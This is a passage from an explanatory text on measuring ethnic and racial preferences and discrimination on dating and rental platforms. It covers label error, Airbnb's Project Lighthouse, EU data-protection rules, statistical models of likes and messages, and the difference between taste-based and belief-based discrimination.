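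### Where group labels come from

Self-reports record how people describe themselves, and are usually the right labels for testing whether members of a group get less exposure. But viewers can respond only to what they perceive. If most viewers think a man who calls himself Moroccan-Dutch is Italian, they may treat him as Italian. Labels from observers capture perceived group membership better if the observers see what the viewers saw and would interpret it similarly, but these labels are slow and expensive to collect.

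Software can infer labels far more cheaply. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, an American method, estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood and of people who share their surname. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) reports that preliminary research inside Airbnb found such methods too inaccurate for measuring gaps in acceptance. One likely reason is that many Black and white Americans share surnames. The errors are also systematic, since the method tends to miss minority members who live in mostly white areas, and those people may differ from the rest of their group in income and other ways.

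### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 200 of them from a minority, and the group labels are right 85% of the time for both groups.

| | Truly minority | Truly majority | Total | Share truly minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled minority | 170 | 120 | 290 | 58.6% |
| Labelled majority | 30 | 680 | 710 | 4.2% |

Although 85% sounds accurate, 41% of the people with a minority label belong to the majority, simply because there are so many more majority users to mislabel. If the true like rates are 20% for the majority and 10% for the minority, the labelled groups will have rates of 19.58% and 14.14%. The 10-point gap has shrunk to about 5.4 points. In general,

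observed gap = true gap × (share truly minority among those labelled minority − share truly minority among those labelled majority),

which here is 10 × (0.586 − 0.042). For a minority of 5%, the same labels would reduce the gap to 2.2 points. Raising accuracy to 95% in the original example would bring it back up to 8.1.

An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed gap by 0.544. These rates usually have to come from a smaller sample of people who have both kinds of label. Dividing also increases the uncertainty, so a margin of 2 points either way becomes 3.7.

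All this assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated to how much viewers like a profile. Suppose viewers treat the groups alike, but half of each group has dark, blurred photographs, which viewers like 10% of the time rather than 20%. If raters label everyone with a dark photograph as minority and everyone else correctly, their mistakes will create a gap of about 8 points, with like rates of 11.7% for the labelled minority and 20% for the labelled majority.

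Which labels are wrong also depends on the question. If viewers respond to perceived ethnicity, and self-reports match their perceptions 85% of the time, then the self-reports are the noisy labels. By the same arithmetic, a company that relied on self-reports would measure a true 10-point gap as about 5.4 points.

### Project Lighthouse

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in the United States in 2020, after guests used the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts turning them away because of their skin colour. The project uses perceived race because, as Basu and colleagues explain, discrimination generally results from how one person perceives another. It is designed to measure gaps without giving Airbnb a list of its customers by race.

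An analyst first counts each guest's acceptances and rejections. If only one guest has one acceptance and two rejections, anyone with access to the booking records can identify that guest from the counts. The team therefore makes the data k-anonymous, which means that each combination of counts in the data must be shared by at least k guests, by averaging the counts of similar guests and removing outliers. In the paper's small example, with k = 2, guests with one and two rejections are both recorded as having 1.5, and a guest with eleven acceptances is removed.

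Airbnb then sends an outside partner each guest's first name and photograph with a random row number, in an encrypted file that only the partner can open. People working for the partner judge what race each guest appears to be, and Airbnb does not allow them to use software for this. The partner returns the row numbers and labels, but Airbnb has not kept the link between row numbers and accounts.

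The data can still reveal a guest's label if every guest with the same combination of numbers has the same label, because anyone who knows the guest's numbers can then work out the label. Wherever this happens, the system changes a label at random, deliberately adding a few errors. Someone who knows a guest's numbers then can't be certain of the label, but may still be able to make a good guess. The system deletes the stored data after 30 days.

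Basu and colleagues ran simulations to test how much this privacy protection weakens the analysis. They simulated between 150,000 and 600,000 booking requests, gave some hosts a treatment that narrowed the acceptance gap, and checked how often the analysis detected the change. With k at 5 or 10, the smallest change they could detect 80% of the time grew by at most a quarter of a percentage point. With k at 100, it grew by a quarter to half a percentage point. Larger samples can offset these increases.

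The published results concern the booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after a guest clicks "Reserve". Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives these figures:

| Guests perceived as | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

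The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 requests. When Airbnb first announced them in 2022, it gave 94.4% for Latino guests. This was probably an error, because Airbnb said in the same announcement that the gap between Black and white guests was the widest. The 2023 figures appear to be the latest, because in September 2026 the project's web page, Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), still listed the December 2024 report as the newest.

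Between 2021 and 2023, the gap between Black and white guests' failure rates fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, mostly because failures became less common for everybody. The relative gap narrowed less. Black guests' attempts failed 1.46 times as often as white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 1.37 times as often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%).

The booking success rate doesn't isolate hosts' choices either, because most reservations go through Instant Book, which needs no decision from the host. If Black and white guests both used Instant Book for 60% of their booking attempts and it always succeeded, an overall gap of 2.7 points would mean a gap of 6.75 points among the requests that hosts decide. But some hosts offer Instant Book only to guests with good past reviews, so the groups may not use it equally. Suppose hosts accept 85% of requests from either group, while 70% of white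 guests' attempts and 55% of Black guests' go through Instant Book. The success rates would be 95.5% and 93.25%, a gap of over 2 points without any host treating the groups differently. The measure also leaves out guests who gave up before clicking to book.

The labels may also differ from hosts' perceptions when they decided, because the partner's raters see a name and a photograph, but hosts now see the photograph only after accepting. Airbnb estimates that hiding the photographs removed roughly a fifth of the gap at the time. It attributes the later improvement partly to wider access to Instant Book and partly to making pending requests more prominent, so that hosts leave fewer unanswered. The published totals have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much either change contributed.

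### Whether European law allows the labels

Lighthouse covers only the United States. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. The annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists the other special categories, which include religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A company can therefore compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. The same rule applies to ethnicity inferred from names, because the inferred label is meant to reveal ethnic origin.

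Explicit consent is one exception. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it is probably insufficient, since some users will decline and the company cannot test whether the rest are representative. Suppose half of a minority's members get 4 displays a day and half get 8, and those with 4 are twice as likely to answer. The respondents will average 5.3 displays a day, while the minority as a whole averages 6. The company can check part of this because it already knows how active and how visible the people who declined are, but it does not know which of them belong to the minority.

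The EU's AI Act has an exception for detecting and correcting bias that could now help an app like Breeze. The exception originally covered only "high-risk" systems, a list that includes recruitment software but not dating apps, so De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in 2025 that it could not help such an app. The European Commission proposed a wider exception in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI, and Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on the package in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The package became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026.

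The new Article 4a allows companies that provide or use "other AI systems" to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Its wording appears to cover dating apps, although it does not name them. The article gives particular weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when a recommender trains on responses to its own suggestions.

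A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data.

Article 4a sets strict conditions on the use of group labels. In January 2026, data protection authorities asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. Under the final text, a company may use the labels only if it cannot check for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also pseudonymise the labels, control access to them and record why it needed them. The article does not require companies to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know whether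 its system is biased can still avoid checking.

Even with permission to process ethnicity data, a company may still lack labels because users may refuse to state their ethnicity. Copying Lighthouse would raise a further difficulty, because Article 4a forbids other parties to receive or access the sensitive data, while Lighthouse depends on an outside partner to create it. Before the work starts, the company should settle whether a contractor working under its instructions counts as another party. The company must also delete the labels once it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. If it wants to check a year later whether the correction has lasted, it may have to collect the labels again.

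## Estimating group preferences from likes, messages and acceptances

An analyst with a display log and group labels can calculate the choice gap between two groups. That gap alone does not measure own-group preference, which concerns candidates who are otherwise similar. If one group's members are older or live further from most viewers, viewers may like them less often for those reasons alone. Analysts usually address this with a statistical model of each person's choices, including refusals.

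### Why couples and message counts mislead

In *Racial Preferences in Dating*, Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues (2006) calculated that 44% of marriages would be interracial if Americans married at random. In the 2000 census, the figure was 4%. Part of the difference comes from where people live and whom they meet, and marriage records do not show whose preferences explain the rest. In a racially mixed town with no interracial marriages, white residents might be refusing Black partners, or Black residents might be refusing white ones.

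Refusals can also make matched pairs similar even when nobody sought a similar partner. In *It takes two to tango*, Topinkova and Diviak (2025) studied July 2017 data on 2,945 users of a Czech dating app in Prague and Brno. They measured a person's desirability by how many users expressed interest in them. Men pursued women more desirable than themselves, but pairs in which both people said yes were closer in desirability. They attribute this similarity to rejection rather than to an initial preference for similar people. Their data do not include ethnicity, but the same problem would affect any attempt to infer ethnic preferences from matches alone.

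Message counts mislead when the analyst does not know who was available to message. On an app for men who have sex with men, 82.5% of the chats that Black users started in Birmingham, Alabama, were with other Black users, compared with 54.8% in Boston, according to *Interaction Patterns of Men Who Have Sex With Men*. But users of every race in Birmingham tended to start chats with Black men, so much of the difference probably reflects who uses the app in each city.

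### Building a model of one choice

Suppose an app has shown Ben several hundred women, and he has liked some and passed on the rest. A logistic model gives each woman a score by adding up contributions from her attributes:

s = a + b₁ × other group + b₂ × age gap + b₃ × distance + b₄ × different education.

"Other group" is 1 if she and Ben belong to different groups and 0 if they belong to the same one. The model then converts the score into a chance of a like:

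p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ).

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance, and lower scores bring the chance closer to zero but never below it. Software finds the values of a and the b's that make the logged likes and passes most probable. Here is how a model with invented coefficients would score Farah, who belongs to another group, is Ben's age and lives 20 km away.

| Term | Coefficient | Farah's value | Contribution |
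|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1.39 | – | −1.39 |
| Other group | −0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Age gap, per ten years | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance, per 10 km | −0.20 | 2 | −0.40 |
| Different education | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | −2.29 |

A score of −2.29 means a 9.2% chance of a like. For a woman of Ben's own group who was otherwise identical to Farah, the score would be −1.79 and the chance 14.3%. For candidates like Farah, the model's estimate of own-group preference is the difference between these chances, about 5 percentage points.

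Published studies usually report the coefficient, which has to be converted to give a probability. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *What Makes You Click?*, fitted a model of this kind to first emails on an American dating site. Their coefficient for a white man looking at a Black woman's profile, rather than a white woman's, is −0.88. In a logistic model, raising e to the coefficient gives the factor that multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), and here that factor is 0.41. A typical white man in their model has an 18.7% chance of writing to a typical white woman, which is odds of 0.187 / 0.813 = 0.230. Multiplying by 0.41 gives odds of 0.095 for an otherwise similar Black woman, or a chance of 8.7%, which is 10 percentage points lower. Hitsch and colleagues write that the chance is "10 percent lower", which a reader could easily misunderstand, because the chance falls by more than half.

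The same coefficient changes the chance by a different number of percentage points depending on how selective the viewer is. It would reduce a 50% chance to 29%, a fall of 21 points, but a 5% chance to 2.1%, a fall of about 3. Two apps can therefore have the same odds ratio but very different choice gaps.

### Comparing each person's choices with their own

People differ greatly in how often they like profiles, and this can create a gap between groups in pooled data even when no one prefers either group. Suppose Ben likes 40% of all profiles and Dev likes 5%, and neither cares about group. The app shows Ben 80 profiles from group A and 20 from group B, and shows Dev 20 from A and 80 from B. Together they like 33 of the 100 profiles from group A and 12 of the 100 from group B, a gap of 21 percentage points.

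The remedy is to give each chooser their own starting point, a, called a fixed effect. The model then compares Ben's response to group B with his response to group A, and does the same for Dev. The fixed effect also accounts for anything else that stays the same across one person's choices, such as how many other options they have outside the app.

When a model estimates a separate starting point for each user, users who saw only one group, or who liked everyone or no one, contribute nothing to the group coefficient. The estimate therefore describes only people who saw both groups and liked some profiles but not others. When each person has seen only a few profiles, estimating so many starting points also exaggerates the other coefficients. Conditional logistic regression avoids this exaggeration by taking the number of likes each person gave as known and modelling only which profiles received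 them.

### First emails on an American dating site

Hitsch and colleagues had a second-by-second record of activity in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. They analysed 597,167 profile views by 3,702 men and 196,363 by 2,783 women. Men sent a first email after 12.5% of views and women after 9%. Their model included a fixed effect for every viewer and terms for age, height, weight, income, education, occupation, religion, politics and other attributes. To measure looks, they paid 100 people, recruited through a University of Chicago mailing list, to rate the photographs.

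Thirty of the 31 coefficients for a partner of another race were negative. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the chance of an email when the candidate is not white but otherwise the same.

| Viewer | Chance with a typical white candidate | Black candidate | Hispanic candidate | Asian candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 18.7% | −10.0 | −3.6 | −5.8 |
| White woman | 15.5% | −7.5 | −6.0 | −11.8 |

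The estimates for other viewers are much less certain. Only 1.6% of the women in the sample, about 45 people, were Black. For a Black man looking at a white woman's profile, the estimate is −5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −9.8 to 0. Hitsch and colleagues note that minority members with strong own-group preferences may have joined specialised sites instead, so their data cannot show whether own-group preference differs between ethnic groups.

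Some of the estimated effect of race could be due to things the model omits. It does not include the profile essays or how far apart two users live within a city, and neighbourhoods in American cities are often racially divided. Men's response to looks is among the strongest effects in the model, with a difference of 0.97 between women in the lowest tenth and those in the second-highest tenth. An omitted trait that mattered as much would have to be roughly 90 percentage points more common among white women than among otherwise similar Black women to explain the whole coefficient of −0.88 for Black women. A gap that large is hard to believe for any single trait, although several weaker ones could add up. For Hispanic women, whose coefficient is −0.26, a gap of 27 points would be enough. The evidence that white men on this site responded to race itself is therefore much stronger for Black women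 than for Hispanic women.

Opening a profile was also a choice. Users searched by age and place, received a list of short profiles with a thumbnail photograph if there was one, and clicked on those they wanted to read. Suppose a man's search returns 100 women from each group. He opens 50 profiles from group A and only the 10 most appealing from group B, then writes to 20% of the women whose profiles he opened in each group. His rate of messages per profile viewed is the same for both groups, but he has written to ten women from group A and two from group B. This kind of screening would make the published estimates too small.

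### A speed-dating experiment

Fisman and colleagues removed that problem by deciding who met whom. They ran speed-dating evenings for Columbia University's graduate students between 2002 and 2004 and used 17 sessions with about 400 participants. In each session the men moved from table to table, spending four minutes with every woman. After each meeting both people privately marked "yes" or "no", giving 5,998 decisions. Gelman (2008), in *The speed-dating data*, points teachers to an anonymised copy, so readers can fit the models themselves.

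The share of meetings after which white and Asian women said yes shows why own-group preference is hard to separate from general popularity.

| | White men | Asian men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 38% | 16% | 22 points |
| Asian women | 45% | 44% | 1 point |

Suppose white men had a general advantage of x points with all women, and every woman favoured her own group by h points. White women's gap would be x + h = 22 and Asian women's would be x − h = 1, so x is 11.5 and h is 10.5. But the same four percentages would result if white men had no general advantage, white women strongly preferred white men, and Asian women had almost no preference. An analyst can determine the size of own-group preference only by assuming something about how it compares between the groups.

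Fisman and colleagues used a simpler model than the logistic one. It predicts the chance of a yes directly, so its coefficients are in percentage points. Like the logistic model, it includes a fixed effect for each chooser. White women were 10 points less likely to say yes to a Black man than to a white man. The gap was 12 points for Hispanic men and 24 points for Asian men. The coefficients for white men's choices were generally smaller and not jointly significant.

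When the researchers controlled for each partner's average rating for looks, white women's gap for Asian men shrank from 24 to 8 points, while the gap for Black men rose slightly, from 10 to 12. Asian men had received lower ratings than other men, even from Asian women. Fisman and colleagues found little sign that a rater's own race affected the ratings, and treated the average as a reasonable measure of looks. If the Asian men in the study happened to be less good-looking, 8 points is the better estimate of how white women responded to race. But if women of every background have absorbed a standard of beauty that favours white faces, the ratings include part of the racial preference, and controlling for them removes that part from the estimate. An audit should report the gap with and without the adjustment, because the choice data cannot show which explanation is right.

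Shared interests raise a similar difficulty. Controlling for participants' ratings of how much they had in common with a partner reduced the own-race preference by about half. But people reported more shared interests with attractive partners, so the ratings partly measured liking. Controlling for more objective measures, such as how similarly the two people had answered questions about 17 activities before the event, left the preference almost unchanged.

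Both studies found stronger own-group preference among women, but their results for men are less consistent. After the adjustment for looks, white men at the speed-dating events were 1 point more likely to say yes to a Black woman than to a white woman, with a margin of error of about 10 points. White men on the dating site were 10 points less likely to write to a Black woman than to a white woman. The settings may explain some of the difference. The speed daters were students at one New York university who had talked to each other before choosing, while the site's users were a broader group judging strangers from a profile.

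### When people avoid likely rejection

A pass can mean that the viewer expects a refusal. Suppose Ben values a date with Gita at 8 and carrying on with his search at 6, and being turned down costs him 1. If she has a 50% chance of accepting, writing to her is worth

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 6.5,

so he writes. If the chance is 20%, it is worth 5.6 and he does not, although he likes her just as much. If Ben expects women of other groups to refuse him more often, the log will show an own-group preference that he does not have.

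Hitsch and colleagues tested in two ways whether fear of rejection affected whom people wrote to. If everyone prefers better-looking partners, fear of rejection should make less attractive people avoid the most attractive ones. But men in the lowest fifth for looks were 10 points more likely to write to a woman in the top tenth than to one in the bottom tenth, and the difference for women writing to men was 8 points. The researchers then added each candidate's estimated chance of replying to the model. This barely changed the preference estimates, and the estimated loss from writing and being rejected was close to zero. Rejection was common online, with 71% of men's first emails and 56% of women's getting no reply. Fisman and colleagues similarly added the other person's actual decision to their model, and their race coefficients did not change.

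A study of OkCupid, another American dating site, gives a reason to doubt that this is conclusive. Kiderra's *Race and Romance, Online*, from the University of California, San Diego, describes how the university's sociologist Kevin Lewis analysed first messages and first replies among 126,134 heterosexual users over two and a half months. Most people wrote to members of their own race, but they answered messages from people of other races more often than earlier research had suggested. After replying to someone of another race, they were also more likely to start interracial contacts themselves, though they returned to their old habits within about a week. Lewis's explanation is that people don't write to those of other races because they expect to be rejected, which he calls "pre-emptive discrimination", and that a message from someone of another race shows them they were wrong.

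If Lewis is right that people's expectations are too pessimistic, the checks by Hitsch and Fisman would miss this, because both used candidates' actual responses and assumed that choosers could predict them. The test based on looks avoids that assumption, but someone willing to approach a very attractive stranger may still expect to be refused because of race. The OkCupid evidence is not conclusive either, because feeling more adventurous one week could explain both why people reply to someone of another race and whom they message next. A site could test whether mistaken expectations hold people back by showing randomly chosen users an accurate figure for how often people of other groups reply to messages like theirs. If those users then wrote to more people of other groups than users who had not seen the figure, mistaken expectations must have been holding them back.

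Reports of the study also show that an apparent preference can depend on whether messages are adjusted for the size of each group. Kiderra writes that Asian and Indian users had the strongest tendency to write to their own group. Global Dating Insights' *Racial barriers in online dating are breakable* (2013) adds that Asian women were far more likely to contact white men. Both statements can be true if white men greatly outnumber Asian men on the site. For example, if 70% of the men are white and 5% are Asian, a woman who writes to 50 white men and 20 Asian men has contacted more white men, but relative to their numbers on the site, she has chosen Asian men at almost six times the rate.

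### Filters and settings that act before any choice

Someone who filters out a group never sees its members, so the log has no record of that person passing on them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 viewers exclude group B, and the other 700 like 20% of the profiles they see from either group. The like rates in the log are equal, and a model with viewer fixed effects detects no preference, because the 300 never saw both groups. If the app shows each profile to everyone it can, a member of group A can expect 200 likes and a member of group B 140. An analyst therefore needs to report how many viewers each group can reach, alongside the like rates.

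On Indian matrimonial sites, users' partner-preference settings are themselves evidence of what they want. For *Smart, Responsible, and Upper Caste Only*, Rajadesingan, Mahalingam and Jurgens (2019) collected profiles from Shaadi.com, where people look for a spouse for themselves or a family member. Users who are not particular about a partner's caste can choose the option "Caste No Bar" when they register. The final dataset had 313,308 profiles of Hindus in India and the United States. To compare generations, the researchers paired Indian users who wrote their own profiles with users whose families wrote them, matching on traits including sex, caste, education and income. The option was chosen in 23.9% of the self-written profiles and 20.8% of the family-written ones. Users with higher income and education were generally more open to other castes, but Brahmins, the highest-ranking caste,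 were the least open.

With tens of thousands of pairs, the 3-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear. The site treats anyone who ignores the question as not open to other castes, so the 76% include both people who care deeply about caste and people who skipped the question. People who write their own profiles may also have been more independent of their families to begin with, as Rajadesingan and colleagues acknowledge. Siblings wrote 43% of the family profiles, so the comparison is not strictly between generations, although parents are usually closely involved whoever writes the profile.

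The researchers argue that users have good reason to answer honestly, because the setting affects who can see them. That effect also complicates any later study of likes on the site. If people who are open to other castes mostly see each other, their acceptances will make members in general look more tolerant than they are.

### When profiles compete with each other

The ranking also affects which profiles appear together. When a viewer can answer yes or no to each profile separately, the logistic model above is a natural choice. But if an app allows one like per list, the viewer may pass on somebody they would have liked on another day. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, distinguish choosing an option because the user likes it from choosing it because it was the best one on offer. A standard model for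 such choices gives each option j on the list a value V and sets

chance of choosing j = exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vₖ),

where the sum covers everything on the list. In their example, two options with values of 3 and 1 get 88.1% and 11.9% of the choices. Adding a third option with a value of 2 reduces the weakest option's share to 9.0%, although the user likes it exactly as much as before. If a system tends to display members of group B beside very popular profiles, their like rate will fall in the same way. The log must therefore record the whole list, so that the model can take the competition into account.

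Even then, the result depends on the formula. Under another plausible model, the weakest option's share falls to 5.3% instead of 9.0%. Krause and Oosterhuis found in simulations that existing models recovered users' preferences reliably only when their assumptions matched how the simulated users chose. Their proposed method uses the data to learn how users choose, and it worked well across the different simulated populations. Competition would not matter if the system decided at random which profiles appear together. Similarly, random displays or weighting by the chance of display can correct for who gets shown at all.

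### How many choices an estimate needs

Suppose an analyst wants to tell a like rate of 20% from one of 18%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of displays each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these rates it is 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1476) / 0.0004, or about 6,000 displays per group. Halving the difference, to 20% against 19%, raises the number to about 25,000.

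The speed-dating dataset is far smaller. White women met white men 1,238 times and Black men 95 times. Even if all those meetings were independent, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how often the women said yes only if that difference was about 13 percentage points or more. Black women met Black men nine times and said yes eight times. That result remained significant when Fisman and colleagues retested it with a method suited to small numbers, but they warn that their findings on Black participants come from a small sample.

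The formula assumes that displays are independent, which is wrong when the same people choose repeatedly. Suppose each viewer sees 100 profiles from each group. If every viewer had the same 2-point preference, 60 viewers would provide the 6,000 displays needed per group. If individual gaps instead vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the analyst needs about 256 viewers, or 25,600 displays per group. Even with unlimited displays per viewer, the study would still need about 196 viewers. The people displayed also differ from one another, so ten thousand responses to 15 members of a minority reveal much less about the group than about those 15 people.

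Software that treats every row of the log as independent will report margins of error that are too small. For the standard errors in their rejection test, Hitsch and colleagues repeatedly sampled users rather than single choices, keeping each person's choices together. A company with millions of log entries should do the same, and should count how many different viewers and candidates the entries involve.

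### Why an average says little about one user

A difference in average like rates does not show how many users have a preference. Suppose an analyst has enough data to be sure that viewers like 20% of group A and 18% of group B, and has ruled out every explanation except preference. Every user might slightly prefer group A. Or nine users in ten might like 20% of each group, while one in ten likes 20% of group A and nobody from group B, which also gives an average of 18% for group B (0.9 × 20%).

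Individual records can distinguish these cases only when they are long. In the app where one user in ten refuses group B, suppose 1,000 users have each seen ten profiles from that group. All 100 refusers will have liked none of them. So will about 97 of the 900 impartial users, because someone who likes 20% of profiles has an 11% chance of passing on ten in a row. If Ben has liked none of the ten, the chance that he refuses the group is therefore about 50%. After 30 profiles, only about one impartial user would still have no likes, so almost every user with no likes would be a refuser.

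A slight preference is practically impossible to detect in one person. Telling Ben's 20% rate for one group from his 18% rate for the other would require the same 6,000 displays per group. At five profiles a day, that would take more than six years, and his tastes and circumstances would probably have changed by then.

Knowing where people come from doesn't solve this. Fisman and colleagues found stronger own-race preference among students from American states where more people supported a ban on interracial marriage, but that is a difference between averages. *State-level pathogen prevalence is associated with fewer interracial marriages* reports a correlation of 0.66 across the 50 states between the level of infectious disease and the share of online daters whose profiles list a racial preference. Even if the correlation were perfect, that share could rise only from 10% to 20% between the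 states with the least and most disease, and most daters in every state would still list no preference.

Coffee Meets Bagel claimed that users with "no preference" still favoured their own ethnicity. This may have been true on average, but it was not evidence about a particular user who had just joined and had not yet liked anyone.

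## Testing whether unequal choices come from dislike, belief or circumstance

Suppose hosts on a rental site accept fewer guests from one group, even when the guests' profiles are otherwise alike. The hosts may dislike the group, or they may expect more trouble from its members, rightly or wrongly. The reason affects what the site should do, because accurate information can correct a mistaken expectation but will not remove dislike.

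### Three hosts with the same record

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory of taste-based discrimination in 1957, describing people who dislike dealing with a group and will give up something, such as a week's rent, to avoid it. In the 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described belief-based discrimination, which economists usually call statistical. A chooser who cannot see how good a candidate is relies partly on beliefs about the candidate's group, and may treat its members worse without disliking them. Phelps and Arrow assumed these beliefs were correct. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows how much harder the analysis becomes when the beliefs may be wrong.

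Their example concerns hiring, but its numbers work equally well for a host who judges guests on a ten-point scale. The host estimates a guest's quality by giving a weight of 20% to what they expect of the guest's group and 80% to the guest's only review. They expect group A to average 5, and accept anyone from group A whose estimate reaches 6. A guest from group A therefore needs a review of 6.25, because 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 6. Suppose the records show that guests from group B need 6.75. Any of these hosts could have produced them:

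| Explanation | True average of group B | Host's expectation | Estimate the host requires | Review needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Accurate expectation | 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| Mistaken expectation | 5 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |

Combinations of dislike and belief can also explain the same decisions. A host who expects 4.5 and requires 6.3 also needs a review of 6.75. Bohren and colleagues call the set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve, and observing more decisions of the same kind cannot show where on the curve a host lies. Economists have often overlooked mistaken beliefs. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, 62% discussed whether the cause was taste or belief, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

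Arrow doubted that dislike alone could explain lasting discrimination in business, since unprejudiced competitors should do better. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes later models that answer this objection. When finding a job takes time, some employers' prejudice can lead all employers to make different offers to equally productive people. Someone without prejudice may therefore treat groups unequally because of other people's prejudice. Arrow's objection hardly applies to dating, because people looking for a partner are not firms that competitors can drive out of business.

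Circumstances can produce the same pattern. If most members of group B live an hour away from Ben, his dates with them may go worse, and he may learn to prefer group A without disliking or misjudging anyone. People also sometimes choose differently when rushed than when they have time to think.

### A biased user and an unlucky one

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that in one important case, no record of someone's choices, however long, would show whether they had misjudged their experiences or had really had worse ones.

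Suppose Ben takes a shared car every week and picks one of several drivers. A ride with a particular driver goes well with probability μ, and Ben learns from his rides whom to pick. But he counts a good ride as good only with probability u, and counts a bad ride as good with probability v. The chance that he counts a ride as good is therefore

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If μ = 0.6, u = 0.7 and v = 0, then ν = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Suppose Dev judges every ride correctly but lives in a city where rides with the corresponding driver go well 42% of the time. If the same formula links the success rates of all their other drivers, nobody can tell Ben from Dev by their choices, however many they observe.

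The theorem assumes that both men start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. In the paper, this rule is Thompson sampling, a standard model of learning by trial and error. Every week, each man draws one plausible success rate for each driver from his current beliefs, then picks the driver with the highest draw.

The proof goes round by round. Before the first ride Ben and Dev have the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of picking each driver. Whichever driver they pick, they have the same chance, ν, of counting the ride as good. Any particular first entry in their memories, such as "driver 2, good", is therefore equally likely for both. Two users with the same entry then hold the same beliefs and have the same chances for the second ride, and so on. The probability of any whole history is a product over the rounds,

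∏ (chance of picking the driver, given the history so far) × (ν if counted as good, 1 − ν if not),

and every factor is the same for both men. If their full histories are equally likely, so are the sequences of picks that an observer sees.

Therefore, no test that uses only these picks can distinguish biased users like Ben from unbiased users like Dev. If a test labels 30% of users like Ben as biased, it will also label 30% of users like Dev as biased, so it misses 70% of the biased users and wrongly labels 30% of the others. The two error rates add up to 100% for every such test. An observer who thought beforehand that Ben had a 50% chance of being biased should still think so after seeing a thousand rides.

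Biechy and colleagues checked the result on simulated users. They trained standard classifiers on 10,000 sequences of each kind, up to 800 choices long, and the classifiers were right 50.0% of the time, give or take 0.3 points. In further simulations, accuracy stayed at about 50% even for users who counted bad outcomes as good more often than good ones. The simulations confirm the mathematics but are not evidence about how real people learn.

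### Extending the argument to groups

The theorem concerns cognitive bias, not prejudice, and assumes the same values of u and v for every option. That kind of bias cannot create a preference between equally good groups. If rides with drivers from groups A and B both go well 60% of the time, Ben counts 42% of each group's rides as good and has no reason to favour either group.

The argument can be extended to prejudice, although Biechy and colleagues do not do so. Let u and v depend on the driver's group g, so that driver k has

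νₖ = u_g μₖ + v_g(1 − μₖ).

Suppose Ben judges rides with group A correctly but counts only 70% of good rides with group B as good. He will learn as though group A succeeded 60% of the time and group B 42%. An unbiased user in a city where those are the true rates will make each choice with the same probability as Ben. The proof needs no other change, because it requires only that each driver has a fixed chance of giving a ride that the user counts as good, and u and v may differ between drivers.

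The extended result applies only when outcomes are either good or bad, the misperception does not change with the user's beliefs, and the observer sees only choices. It also describes people who learn from repeated outcomes, while many dating app users like hundreds of profiles before they meet anyone. A more realistic model that still allowed for Ben and Dev would only add explanations for the same choices. Outside knowledge can rule out some explanations. For example, if an analyst knows that drivers from group B are just as good in Dev's city, Dev cannot be an unbiased user who has learned otherwise from long experience.

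Ride outcomes would also distinguish Ben from Dev. Ben's rides go well 60% of the time and Dev's 42%, and about 60 rides with known outcomes would usually be enough to tell those rates apart. But the outcomes must be measured by something other than the user's opinion, such as arrival times. Ben and Dev consider equal shares of their rides good, so their honest ratings would look the same.

Objective results would show that Ben undervalues rides with group B, but not why. He might misremember the rides, or he might dislike the drivers and so enjoy good rides less. These explanations are even harder to tell apart for dates, because whether a date went well depends largely on how the two people felt about it.

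### Making a favourite option fail

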